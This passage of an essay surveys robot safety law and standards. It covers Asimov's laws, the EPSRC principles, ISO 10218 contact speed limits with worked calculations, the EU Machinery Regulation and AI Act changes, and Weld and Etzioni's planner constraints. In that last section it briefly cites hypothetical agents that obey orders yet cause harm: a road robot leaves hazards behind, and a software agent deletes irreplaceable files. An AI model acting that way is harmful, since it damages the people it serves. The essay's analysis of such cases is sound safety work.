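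Loughlin's main complaint about ethical codes was that the people who follow them are not the ones to worry about. He had recently filled in a visa form that asked whether he had ever committed an act of terrorism, and he doubted that the question made the country much safer. This is a fair criticism of voluntary codes, but it applies less well to machinery law, and if pushed further it would count against all law. Machinery law doesn't rely on a manufacturer's good character, because inspectors can examine the machine and courts can punish the owner.

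He also argued that whether a robot is ethical depends "on the intent of the person controlling them" and not on the technology. Intent may settle who is at fault when someone uses a robot as a weapon, but most injuries by machines involve no bad intent. Neither the maker nor the user of a saw wants it to cut off a finger. Intent offers even less guidance when harm occurs without a fault.

### Robots as products

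The UK's research councils produced a fuller version of the view. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. Their five rules went online in 2011, and a journal later published them with the commentary as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), *Principles of Robotics*. Winfield was one of the authors. In paraphrase, the rules are:

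1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law, as far as practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured objects, and nobody should design them to deceive and exploit vulnerable users.
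5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues called their rules principles for robotics, "not robots". They rejected Asimov's Laws as impractical because a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm, and cannot understand every order when people themselves get confused by instructions. Their most important objection was that Asimov's Laws treat robots as if they were people, when the law should bind the humans who design and use robots.

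On safety, the group pointed to the existing standards, test methods and approval marks for household appliances and toys. They wanted the robotics industry to adopt such rules and tests, or develop new ones, as soon as possible, before robots reached the market. They also noted that robots may learn, and that users may make them do things their designers never foresaw. They thought designers should therefore think ahead and owners should supervise, for example when a parent buys a robot for a child to play with.

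The group went beyond ordinary product law. They deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners build "self defence" into robots, such as taser shocks against thieves, and acknowledged that this was stricter than existing law. They suggested a public register of who is responsible for each robot, like the one for cars, or a searchable online licence for every robot. They also wanted anyone dealing with a robot to be able to find out what it really is. The group still treated robots as tools, but wanted stricter requirements for their makers and owners than those for typical tools. Their principles therefore support the first view in rejecting rules for the machine itself, but lean towards the second view in adding requirements.

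The commentary is also ambiguous where Boden and colleagues write that people can make sure that robots' actions "are designed to obey the laws humans have made". For a robot with a fixed path, this means choosing a lawful path. But a delivery robot that plans its own route has to stop at red lights its designer never saw, and the practical way to achieve that is to build the traffic rules into its planning. Deciding who is responsible therefore doesn't settle what that person must put into the machine, and they may be able to do their duty only by giving it a behavioural rule.

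### Keeping responsibility with people

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write the principles, has argued most persistently that robots must not take the blame for what they do. In *Robots should be slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that robots should have no legal or moral responsibility, because people own them completely and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by specifying a robot's intelligence or how the robot acquires it. The indirect route is meant to cover machines that learn. A manufacturer that trains a robot on millions of examples did not write each movement, but it chose the examples and decided when to stop training and start selling.

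In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) later explained the motives behind the rules. The research council feared that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and wanted to draw attention to robots' safety. The academics themselves added the points about responsibility and deception, knowing that some colleagues would dislike these additions. They agreed almost unanimously that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma. People eagerly invest their identity in machines, and a company or government could exploit this confusion by presenting a robot as responsible for its actions.

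The third principle, that robots are products, was partly meant to stop manufacturers from escaping liability by claiming that robots are unique. Bryson held that a robot's maker should be exactly as responsible for its working to specification as the maker of a car or a power tool. She also held that a robotic car or power tool should be safer than an ordinary one. Someone who finds an empty car smashed into their house can trace its owner by the number plate, and they should be able to trace a robot's owner in the same way. She concluded that existing law should be adequate for both consumers and manufacturers.

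The worry about blame counts strongly against making robots legally responsible. A robot has no money to pay an injured person, and punishing it would not deter its manufacturer. But most proposals for special safety principles do not involve legal responsibility for robots. A technical requirement on the manufacturer gives an injured person another basis for a claim against it. For example, if the law limited the speed of a robot arm carrying hot oil and the arm exceeded the limit, the victim's case would be easier to prove.

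Behavioural rules are more open to the objection, because a manufacturer could say that it had installed the right rule and the robot misapplied it. But courts could treat a misapplied rule as a product defect, like a guard that falls off. Whether manufacturers would escape liability this way depends on how legislators write the rules and how courts read them, so Bryson's argument supports careful drafting more than it supports having no rules.

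Holding a person responsible for a robot also does not restore what the worker it replaced used to do. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, objected that if humans are responsible and robots are not, replacing humans with robots removes responsible agents, and someone must work out the consequences. For example, a care worker who carries soup to a frail patient is answerable for a spill, but can also see that the patient's hands are shaking and put the bowl down. If a robot takes over, the law can still hold someone at the company that built it answerable, but nobody at the company can see the patient's hands.

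Even people who share Bryson's starting point sometimes also place requirements on the machine. Brown describes three laws that the robotics researcher Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods proposed in 2009. Because humans deploy robots, the first law requires the combined system of people and robots to meet high safety and ethical standards. But the third allows a robot to protect itself only after it has transferred control of its task, such as driving a bus, to a human. The robot therefore needs a way to transfer control, since a responsible person can hardly take over without one.

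Bryson did not think compliance would be easy. A robot in a family home picks up conversations and routines, and the family may forget that it can send this information elsewhere. She wrote that making such a technology comply with ordinary standards of privacy and safety is "a non-trivial task". Someone can agree and still think these are the right standards, but much of the practical dispute is about how to comply with them, because a standard can't protect people if nobody knows how to meet it or test whether it has been met.

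### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known recent defence of the view, is about artificial intelligence in general. In the essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They called it a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and argued that keeping control would not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs.

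Their account of control addresses the objection that nobody directs an autonomous machine's movements. Having a person approve each action is only one form of control, and often an impractical one. Engineers can also limit what a system can access, monitor and audit it, and add fail-safes and circuit breakers that act when something goes wrong. Many of these methods come from older fields such as system safety and computer security. On a home robot, they might include a fixed limit on the arm's force and a record of every near miss for the manufacturer to review. None of these measures requires the robot to understand why burning people is bad.

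Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a system's own judgment makes a good main defence against misuse, because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the system does not have. An AI model asked for a persuasive email may be unable to tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, and a home robot told to fetch the bleach may be unable to tell whether its owner wants to clean a sink or poison a neighbour. They concluded that many of the defences belong elsewhere, such as in the email filters that catch fraudulent messages. This is a serious argument against relying on behavioural rules, but a weaker one against using them alongside other protections. A robot that fails to detect a poisoner's plan could still decline to hand the bottle to a three-year-old it can see.

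The essay also forecast that AI would spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations need time to adapt and safety rules hold them back. The argument about control can hold even if this forecast is wrong, but it would be harder to act on. Engineers learned how to guard machines partly by studying accidents over many years, and rapid adoption would leave less time for this between the first injuries and widespread use.

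Later in 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable, since familiar technologies have also had large effects that nobody foresaw. Its authors then wrote a joint article with members of the *AI 2027* team, who had published a scenario in which AI quickly becomes far more capable than people. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do the full range of what people can do. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and came into use in the near future. So even the view's best-known defenders do not apply it to every machine that anyone might build.

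### Autonomy as a design choice

Supporters of existing practice also argue that autonomy does not break its assumptions, because someone chooses to let a robot decide its own movements and could choose otherwise. If a designer cannot say what a home robot will do with a pan of hot oil, the designer can follow the first step of the existing three-step method and remove the hazard, by building a robot that does not lift pans or one that works only in an empty kitchen. An engineer who gives a machine more freedom than anyone can assess has done the job badly under the present rules, so new rules would be redundant.

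This reply corrects the common habit of describing autonomy as a natural force that the law must catch up with. It also fits Bryson's claim that people determine a robot's behaviour, even if indirectly. It works in practice as long as a restricted machine is still worth buying. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner moves autonomously, but it is so light and weak that its maker has little need to predict its route.

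The reply is weaker when customers buy a machine for its freedom of action. A household may want a robot because it can handle a pan, a knife or a bottle of bleach without a new program for each. Removing those abilities would eliminate most of the hazards but also most of the robot's usefulness, and machinery law lets designers consider whether a machine can still do its job. The designer then has to move to the second step and find safeguards for actions that nobody has listed in advance. Under existing practice, the designer must reduce the risk but has few tested safeguards of that kind.

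Supporters could accept this and insist that nobody should sell such a robot until those safeguards exist. That position would be consistent, and stricter than the tool argument suggests. But an inspector enforcing it would need to know how much freedom a robot may have, and what evidence a manufacturer must show before a robot may carry hot oil around people. The answers would be technical requirements written specifically for machines that choose their own movements.

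## The case for keeping the principles and adding requirements

Lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to write requirements of this kind. They have kept the aims of machinery safety and the three-step method, and have added requirements where they thought autonomy had undermined the existing ones. They did this mostly because they found gaps in a working system of rules, not because of arguments about robots and tools.

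The aims and procedure of the safety principles do not depend on who chooses a machine's movements, but many of the older technical requirements refer to an operator, and an autonomous machine may not have one. Europe's previous machinery law, a directive from 2006, assumed that every mobile machine had a driver who rode on it, walked beside it or steered it from a distance, and it set no requirements for machines without one. When the European Union replaced the directive, it cited a European Commission report of February 2020 that found gaps in product safety law concerning artificial intelligence, connected devices and robotics.

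### Ladkin's coffee-pouring robot

Some safety engineers had noticed the problem much earlier. In *Securing the Interface* (2009), Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld told a system safety conference that anyone looking for principles of safe robot behaviour would find little beyond Asimov's Laws, which they would also have found forty years before. The one exception he acknowledged was that health and safety law required interlocks on fixed industrial robots, so that people could come within reach only while the robot was disabled. Such interlocks can't be used when a robot must pour coffee into a cup someone is holding, because the robot has to operate within the person's reach.

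Ladkin did not think every robot accident called for new principles. He described a technical meeting at which an android in the room suddenly began to move rapidly. A researcher elsewhere was loading new software into it and did not realise the robot was already running the software. Ladkin thought an interlock and an ordinary duty of care could prevent this.

The coffee robot was harder. It might pour coffee on a person's head because it mistakes the head for the place where the cup should be, or because its program directs it to pour there. To deal with such cases, Ladkin proposed four criteria for any task that people and machines carry out together. In plain words, they are these:

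- The people and machines involved must have compatible views of the situation. A robot that takes a head for a cup violates this.
- No safety decision may demand more reasoning, or faster action, than the person or machine responsible for it can manage.
- Everyone who needs certain facts to do the task safely must know what those facts really are.
- For every combination of those facts that can arise, each participant must have a procedure to follow.

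Ladkin drew the criteria largely from accidents and near-accidents in older kinds of automation. When a Lufthansa airliner landed at Warsaw in 1993, its automatic systems did not register enough weight on the wheels, so the wing panels that help an aircraft brake did not deploy. Ladkin suggested that the pilots might have taken off again if they had known. His colleague Bernd Sieker found a violation of the fourth criterion in the German rules for dispatching trains on quiet single-track lines. When he converted the rules into a formal model, he found situations for which they specified no next step.

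All four criteria are requirements for the designer of the whole system, including the people in it, rather than laws for the robot to consult. A designer could add them to an ordinary risk assessment by asking, for each hazard, what the robot and the person each believe at that moment. Ladkin was therefore an early supporter of the second view, even though he began with Asimov.

Ladkin called his proposed criteria far from complete and said it was unclear how to ensure that everyone always knows the relevant facts. The criteria also deal better with the robot that mistakes a head for a cup than with the one programmed to pour on the head, since that robot and its victim may have the same information about where the head is. A designer could partly address this weakness by counting the robot's next action among the facts that the person must know. The European Union's requirement that some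 autonomous machines communicate what they are about to do has much the same effect.

### What changed in ISO 10218

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its first part is for robot manufacturers and its second is for integrators, the companies that install robots for a particular job. Because ISO 10218 covers one type of machine, it takes precedence over general standards such as ISO 12100 where they conflict. ISO published a new edition in 2025 to replace the 2011 edition, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the two chapter by chapter.

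The new edition divides robots into two classes. The safety functions of Class I robots, which are small, weak and slow, must reach performance level b, while those of the more powerful Class II robots must reach level d. This applies the old idea that protection should match the possible harm. The edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who gains access to a networked robot might change its speed limit or switch off a safeguard. The first part now explicitly covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and its list of defined terms has grown from 38 to 81.

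The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", or cobot, which manufacturers use to sell robots that work beside people. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* that only an application can now count as collaborative, and only after someone has verified and validated it. An application is the whole job, including the robot's tool, the object it handles and the place where it works.

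Hamrikova and colleagues describe experiments at the German Aerospace Center that support adding requirements. Researchers drove a lightweight robot holding tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle into animal tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. When the robot's force and speed limits were on, the researchers saw no injuries, but they still concluded that robots working with people should not carry sharp-edged tools.

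The standard now recognises three ways for people and robots to share a space while the robot is working:

- **Hand guiding.** A person moves the arm directly.
- **Speed and separation monitoring.** Sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can touch it.
- **Power and force limiting.** The robot may touch people, but only gently enough to stay within set limits.

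The 2011 edition had a fourth, a monitored stop while someone is in the robot's space. The new edition treats this as an ordinary safety function.

Hartmann and colleagues do not list machine learning among the main changes, so the standard does not cover it prominently, if it covers it at all. This hardly matters for the fenced welding arm, because the fence and interlock work the same way whether a programmer or a trained neural network chose the arm's path. It matters more when the safety function itself relies on machine learning, such as a camera system that recognises people and slows the arm. The camera might overlook someone in a dark coat even though none of its parts has failed, and a performance level does not measure this kind of error.

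ISO 10218 does not cover the home robot, since the new edition excludes consumer products for domestic use and service robots that interact with the public. The closest standard is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots, including mobile servants. It follows the usual order of risk assessment and risk reduction, and it lists incorrect autonomous decisions among the hazards designers must consider. A designer can reduce that risk by making wrong decisions rarer or by limiting the damage they can do. ISO had therefore already included a machine's decisions in the ordinary procedure, although listing a hazard does not give designers a tested way to control it.

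### Speed limits for robots that touch people

Power and force limiting is the best example of an added numerical requirement. ISO introduced the limits in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates them unchanged.

The limits come largely from measurements of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. They pressed slowly, so the tests resembled being trapped more than being struck. Because people tolerate brief loads better, ISO allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second.

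A designer cannot directly control how hard a collision will be, but can control the robot's speed. ISO therefore uses a simple model to convert the permitted force into a maximum speed. The robot is one mass, the body part is another, and the flesh between them is a spring. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The robot approaches at speed v relative to the body part. As they collide, the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed.
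2. Momentum is conserved, so the energy that has gone into the spring by then is ½μv². Here μ is the reduced mass, which combines the robot's effective mass m_R and the body part's mass m_H: μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).
3. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds energy F²/2k.
4. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the maximum speed.

v = F/√(μk)

As everyday experience suggests, the formula requires a robot to move more slowly if it is heavier or might hit a stiff part of the body, such as the back of the hand. Stiff tissue deforms little on impact, so it absorbs little energy.

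Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, considered a robot arm that descends towards a table and traps someone's hand. The moving parts of their UR10e arm weigh about 30 kilograms. Under ISO's approximation, the effective mass is half of that plus any load, so an unloaded arm counts as 15 kilograms. The table prevents the hand from moving away, so the calculation treats the hand as infinitely heavy, which makes μ equal to the robot's 15 kilograms. The permitted force on a trapped hand is 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and the hand's stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre.

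v = 140/√(15 × 75,000) = 0.13 metres per second

At that speed, the arm takes nearly eight seconds to travel one metre. If the hand is struck but not trapped, the permitted force and speed both double. The table below gives these results alongside those for a lighter KUKA arm. The last row comes from *Safe physical HRI* (2019), which does the calculation for a brief blow from a 23.9-kilogram robot to a 40-kilogram body part, such as the chest.

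| Contact | Permitted force F (N) | Stiffness k (N/m) | Reduced mass μ (kg) | Maximum speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e, hand trapped | 140 | 75,000 | 15 | 0.13 |
| UR10e, hand not trapped | 280 | 75,000 | 15 | 0.26 |
| KUKA arm, hand trapped | 140 | 75,000 | 10 | 0.16 |
| KUKA arm, hand not trapped | 280 | 75,000 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 23.9 kg robot, chest | 240 | 25,000 | 9.2 | 0.50 |

The formula does not depend on why the robot is moving. Its terms are masses, a stiffness and a force, which the designer can measure or look up before anyone writes the planning software. A separate speed monitor can then cut the power whenever the arm goes faster than 0.13 metres per second. If the software mistakes a hand for a cup, or someone has tampered with it so that it aims for the hand, the arm still reaches the hand no faster than the limit allows. Such a limit therefore remains useful even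 when nobody can predict the robot's decisions.

This holds only if the monitor is independent of the planning software. Otherwise, an error in one could disable the other. The designer must also assume the heaviest load the robot might pick up. If the UR10e carried five kilograms, its effective mass would rise to 20 kilograms and its permitted speed would fall to 0.11 metres per second. The model leaves out the motors, which can keep pushing after the first impact, so the robot also needs a limit on force or a way to detect contact and stop.

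The formula is only approximate. Svarny and colleagues drove the two arms into a measuring device more than 400 times each and found that the force of impact could more than double from one part of the workspace to another. ISO's formula sometimes overestimated the force, which makes a robot needlessly slow, and sometimes underestimated it, which could make the robot dangerous. The researchers then fitted their own model to a small set of measurements. Its worst underestimate was under 4 percent for the UR10e and about 9 percent for the KUKA arm, so they suggested adding 10 percent to its predictions for safety. These errors don't undermine the requirement, because an integrator can measure the force at the actual workstation instead of relying on the formula.

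According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of the new ISO 10218 also has a reduced-speed mode, in which any contact below 0.25 metres per second counts as safe. That is almost twice the speed the formula allows the UR10e when it could trap a hand, so an integrator who relied on the simpler rule could exceed the pain limit.

The limits have two larger gaps for the home robot. The volunteers in Mainz were healthy adults, and a toddler or a frail older person may be hurt more easily. The limits also cover only the robot pressing or striking a person, so it could spill hot oil on someone or hand over the wrong medicine while staying within the limits.

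### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation goes further than ISO 10218 in regulating machines that learn or move around by themselves. It keeps the three-step method in the same order and extends the risk assessment that comes before those steps. Manufacturers must now consider software updates they foresee at the time of sale, and hazards that could arise later as the machine's behaviour evolves in the ways they intend.

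The regulation also restricts what learning may change. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and the machine must not alter its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A warehouse robot could learn a quicker route between shelves, for example, but it must not learn to save time by keeping less distance from people. If the machine's safety depends on software, the manufacturer must enable it to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, so that authorities can check compliance. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

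The regulation adds requirements for autonomous mobile machinery to make up for the lack of a driver. The machine must either work inside an area enclosed by guards or protective devices or detect nearby people, domestic animals and obstacles. It must do both if the risk assessment requires it. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but the machine must not operate when the function is inactive.

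The supervisor may only stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working. Presumably legislators did not want anyone to drive a heavy machine without seeing its surroundings. But the restriction also applies to stopping, so a supervisor whose camera fails might be unable to stop the machine remotely. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving it orders.

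These provisions suit a tractor or a warehouse truck better than a home robot. A farm can appoint a supervisor, but the only person in a home may be elderly and asleep. The manufacturer could supervise the robot from a call centre, but the supervisor would then need to see into the person's bedroom.

#### Outside assessment of learning safety components

In the European Union, manufacturers check most machinery for compliance themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components that rely on machine learning and whose behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving. The same applies to such systems built into a machine, unless they have already been assessed and passed as separate products. Legislators said they required this because the systems depend on data, are hard to understand, and are autonomous and connected. The rules are less strict for hand-fed circular saws, whose manufacturers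 can avoid outside assessment by following the official standards.

The requirement applies only to learning that performs a safety function. A trained camera system that stops the home robot when a child comes near would need outside assessment. The trained planner that has the robot carry hot oil past the child might not, because its function is housework. Assessing only the camera system makes sense if it can prevent every serious consequence of a bad plan. If it can't, the planner could cause serious harm without ever having been assessed by an outsider.

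It is also unclear which systems count as "self-evolving", because the regulation does not define the term. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that most machine learning systems adapt during training and then remain fixed once sold. The regulation's preamble excludes software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A fixed neural network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense, so manufacturers can find support both for counting it as self-evolving and for excluding it.

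The European Commission is preparing a guide that may help. In November 2026 it released four chapters, on seats, vibration, overhead power lines, and control systems and cybersecurity, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The editors had not yet fully approved the material on safety functions that use artificial intelligence or finished the explanations on autonomous mobile machines. The guide will not be legally binding, and manufacturers will have little time to act on its recommendations before the regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027.

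### How the Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act

Until the summer of 2026, a learning safety component in a machine was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components, cover matters such as risk management, the quality of training data, human oversight and accuracy. A manufacturer might have had to show separately that a person-detecting camera complied with each law.

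Legislators removed most of this overlap through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which took effect three days later. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) moves machinery to a different section of an annex to the AI Act, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to artificial intelligence in machines. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

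As well as reproducing the technical requirements, the Commission must reflect the AI Act's provisions on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until the Commission adopts AI standards or specifications for machinery, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, says the change reorganises duties rather than removing them. It adds that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For up to a year and a half, the Machinery Regulation will apply without these additions, but its existing requirements on learning and autonomy will still be in force.

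The Omnibus also clarified that a system that only provides convenience or improves efficiency is not a safety component under the AI Act, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The home robot's planner might count as one, because a badly planned trip with hot oil could burn someone. But the high-risk requirements also depend on whether the product needs outside assessment, so they still might not apply to the planner.

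With this change, Europe adopted the second view more fully than before. Legislators added the new requirements for artificial intelligence to machinery law instead of leaving them to a separate code, so that a designer covers a blade and a neural network in the same risk assessment.

### The United States and Japan

The United States has no general law like the Machinery Regulation that sets safety requirements for machines before they are sold. The federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, has no standard specifically for robots. It applies its general rules on guarding and lockout, along with employers' broad duty to keep workers free from recognised serious hazards. The American national standard for industrial robots follows ISO 10218 but is voluntary. The CPSC would normally be responsible for home robots. It can recall a dangerous product or write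 a mandatory rule, though its long and unsuccessful attempt to require saw brakes suggests how difficult making such rules can be.

US laws are thus closer to the first view, while US standards are closer to the second. This approach lets companies try new designs without waiting for legislators to define them. But a manufacturer can sell an autonomous machine before anyone outside the company has examined it, and the public may learn of a missing safeguard only after someone is hurt.

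Japan began with a specific rule for robots. Its workplace safety regulations require employers to put up a fence, or take equivalent measures, where an operating industrial robot could endanger workers. The rule exempts robots whose motors are all rated at 80 watts or less. In 2013 the labour ministry clarified that employers could use a more powerful robot without a fence if a risk assessment showed that it posed no danger to workers, or if the robot and its installation met the ISO standards.

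The Japanese rule shows how an added requirement can become a burden. Requiring a fence made sense while factory robots were strong and could not sense people, but it also kept out machines designed to work safely beside people. The ministry kept the aim and let employers achieve it in another way. Like American workplace law, the rule applies to employers, so neither helps much in a private house, where no employer assesses the risk.

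### Liability when a product changes after sale

A company must comply with safety law before it sells a machine, and liability law determines who pays if the machine injures someone. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software as a product. A manufacturer remains liable for a defect that appears after sale if the cause was still under its control, such as a faulty update or the lack of an update needed for safety. When deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

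If a home robot teaches itself to take corners too fast and knocks someone over, its maker cannot escape liability just by pointing out that the robot was slower when it left the factory. If the owner hires a workshop to install a stronger arm, the workshop may have to pay for injuries the arm causes. Similarly, under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a change the manufacturer did not plan must reassess the machine's compliance if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and calls for significant new protection.

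These rules address Bryson's worry that companies might blame their robots, because a person or a company always remains responsible. They also give manufacturers a financial reason to monitor what their machines learn.

### The objection that this adds too much

Supporters of the first view can reply that the manufacturer's general duty to reduce risk already covers the risks from learning. New clauses also burden companies. The European Union estimates that about 98 percent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, and a firm with twenty employees may struggle to work out whether its vision system is "self-evolving". Legislators accepted part of this argument when they passed the Digital Omnibus to remove duplicated duties.

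The contact limits also have a drawback. Svarny and colleagues report that strict speed limits have held back the use of robots beside people. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot could trivially meet the safety limits by staying switched off, so they argue that designers must consider usefulness as well as safety. If a collaborative arm is too slow to be worth buying, the factory may keep a worker in a repetitive job that strains the back, or install a faster arm behind a fence.

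Most of the additions affect only the machines that need them. In the European Union, a safety requirement applies only if the machine presents the corresponding hazard, so the maker of a table saw can ignore the provisions on learning and supervision. The regulation also specifies results and lets manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standards if they can show safety in another way. Engineers can also reduce how much the speed limits slow a robot's work. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes systems that let a robot work quickly while people are far away and slow it to a safe contact speed as they approach.

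A general duty is also of little use to someone who doesn't know how to fulfil it. An integrator told to "reduce the risk of contact" has to guess how much is enough, whereas a limit of "no faster than 0.13 metres per second where the arm could trap a hand" can be programmed, tested and enforced. The vague provisions are harder to defend. Until someone settles what "self-evolving" means, the requirement for outside assessment places much of the burden of a specific rule on manufacturers without giving them the certainty that is its main benefit.

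### The objection that the machine's choices remain ungoverned

The opposite complaint is that none of these added requirements governs the machine's own decisions. Tobias Mahler, a law professor at the University of Oslo, notes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024) that the Machinery Regulation shares Asimov's concern with avoiding harm but addresses people instead of robots. He considers that a wise choice and the regulation an essential foundation, but he finds that it doesn't regulate robots comprehensively. It covers safety, but a robot that moves among patients and staff in a hospital also raises other questions.

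Earlier critics thought the idea of safety itself was too narrow. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) argued that robot standards concentrated on collisions and neglected mental health, cybersecurity and the way machines change over time. The Machinery Regulation has since addressed some of these concerns, covering psychological stress from working with machines, protection against tampering and the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour. Practice may lag behind the law, however. Hamrikova and colleagues report that researchers still lack an agreed method for assessing the psychological effects of working with robots.

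Some critics doubt that any assessment before sale can be enough. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft paper from the company Wybe Labs, proposes to keep measuring how far a robot and its surroundings differ from the conditions in which it passed its tests. The surroundings matter because an unchanged robot may become unsafe when a warehouse rearranges its aisles. The paper acknowledges that nobody can measure the difference from test conditions directly, so a company would have to infer it from indirect signs. The idea is still untested, but it is compatible with the second view because continuous monitoring would be one more requirement on the manufacturer. The Commission's forthcoming rules on monitoring machines after sale may lead in the same direction.

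None of this answers the simplest form of the objection. The home robot could still hand a small child the bread knife even if every added safety function worked and the robot moved slowly, stayed in the kitchen and kept its records.

A supporter of the second view can reply that the manufacturer would still have broken the law, because it should have foreseen the child's request and defined the robot's task to exclude handing knives to children.

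This reply is legally sound, but it leaves the engineer with a practical problem. A speed monitor can enforce a limit regardless of what the robot is doing, but it cannot enforce "no knives for children". The manufacturer can probably meet that requirement only by giving the robot a behavioural rule or by making it unable to pick up knives.

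## The case for rules on what the machine itself chooses to do

A home robot can use the same arm movement to hand a bottle of bleach to a toddler as to an adult cleaning the bath. It can do both slowly and gently, so no limit on speed or force can prevent the first while allowing the second. Supporters of behavioural rules conclude that a machine that chooses its own actions must tell the two apart itself.

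The danger in such cases depends on what the objects are and who is nearby. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for avoiding such dangers. Its examples include not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A designer could deal with any one such danger in hardware, for instance by fitting a bleach cupboard with a lock the robot can't open. But a house contains thousands of objects that are harmless alone and dangerous in some combination, and nobody can list all those combinations in advance.

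### Weld and Etzioni's two constraints

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, made an early attempt to turn part of the First Law into something a program could check. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Their examples include two machines that do exactly what people told them to do but cause harm in the process. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent frees disk space by deleting files that nobody can replace.

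Weld and Etzioni worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. They considered giving the planner a score for every possible state of the world, but it might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. Making it prove that each action was harmless would also take too long. They chose two simpler constraints that an ordinary planner could handle.

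A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. It overrides orders, so an agent that can obey only by breaking the constraint must refuse. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ its state after the agent's jth action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if the following holds for every action j and everything to which condition C could apply:

If C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

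The starting state matters because the agent must not cause new violations but need not repair old ones. If the constraint protects a user's private files and one of them is already public, the agent may leave it public. Dont-disturb constraints therefore can never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. The drawback is that a home robot could roll past a bottle of bleach that someone else had left on the floor and still satisfy them.

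A "restore" constraint is weaker. The agent may make the condition false for a while, but must make it true again by the end, unless the order itself requires otherwise. If Wₙ is the state after the last action, the definition is:

If C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wₙ, or the goal requires C to be false.

Under a restore constraint, an agent may decompress a file to print it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. A home robot could open a drawer to fetch a spoon and then close it. Weld and Etzioni let orders override these constraints because they thought tidiness, unlike safety, should not prevent an agent from doing what the user wants.

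The planner satisfies restore constraints by first working out how to achieve the goal and then adding steps to clean up. It checks those steps for new messes, since wiping a counter can put crumbs on the floor, and it gives up on any mess it can't clear. The method can fail if the planner starts with an action that makes a permanent mess when another action would have made none. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, and they pointed out that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

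### The disk-cleaning example

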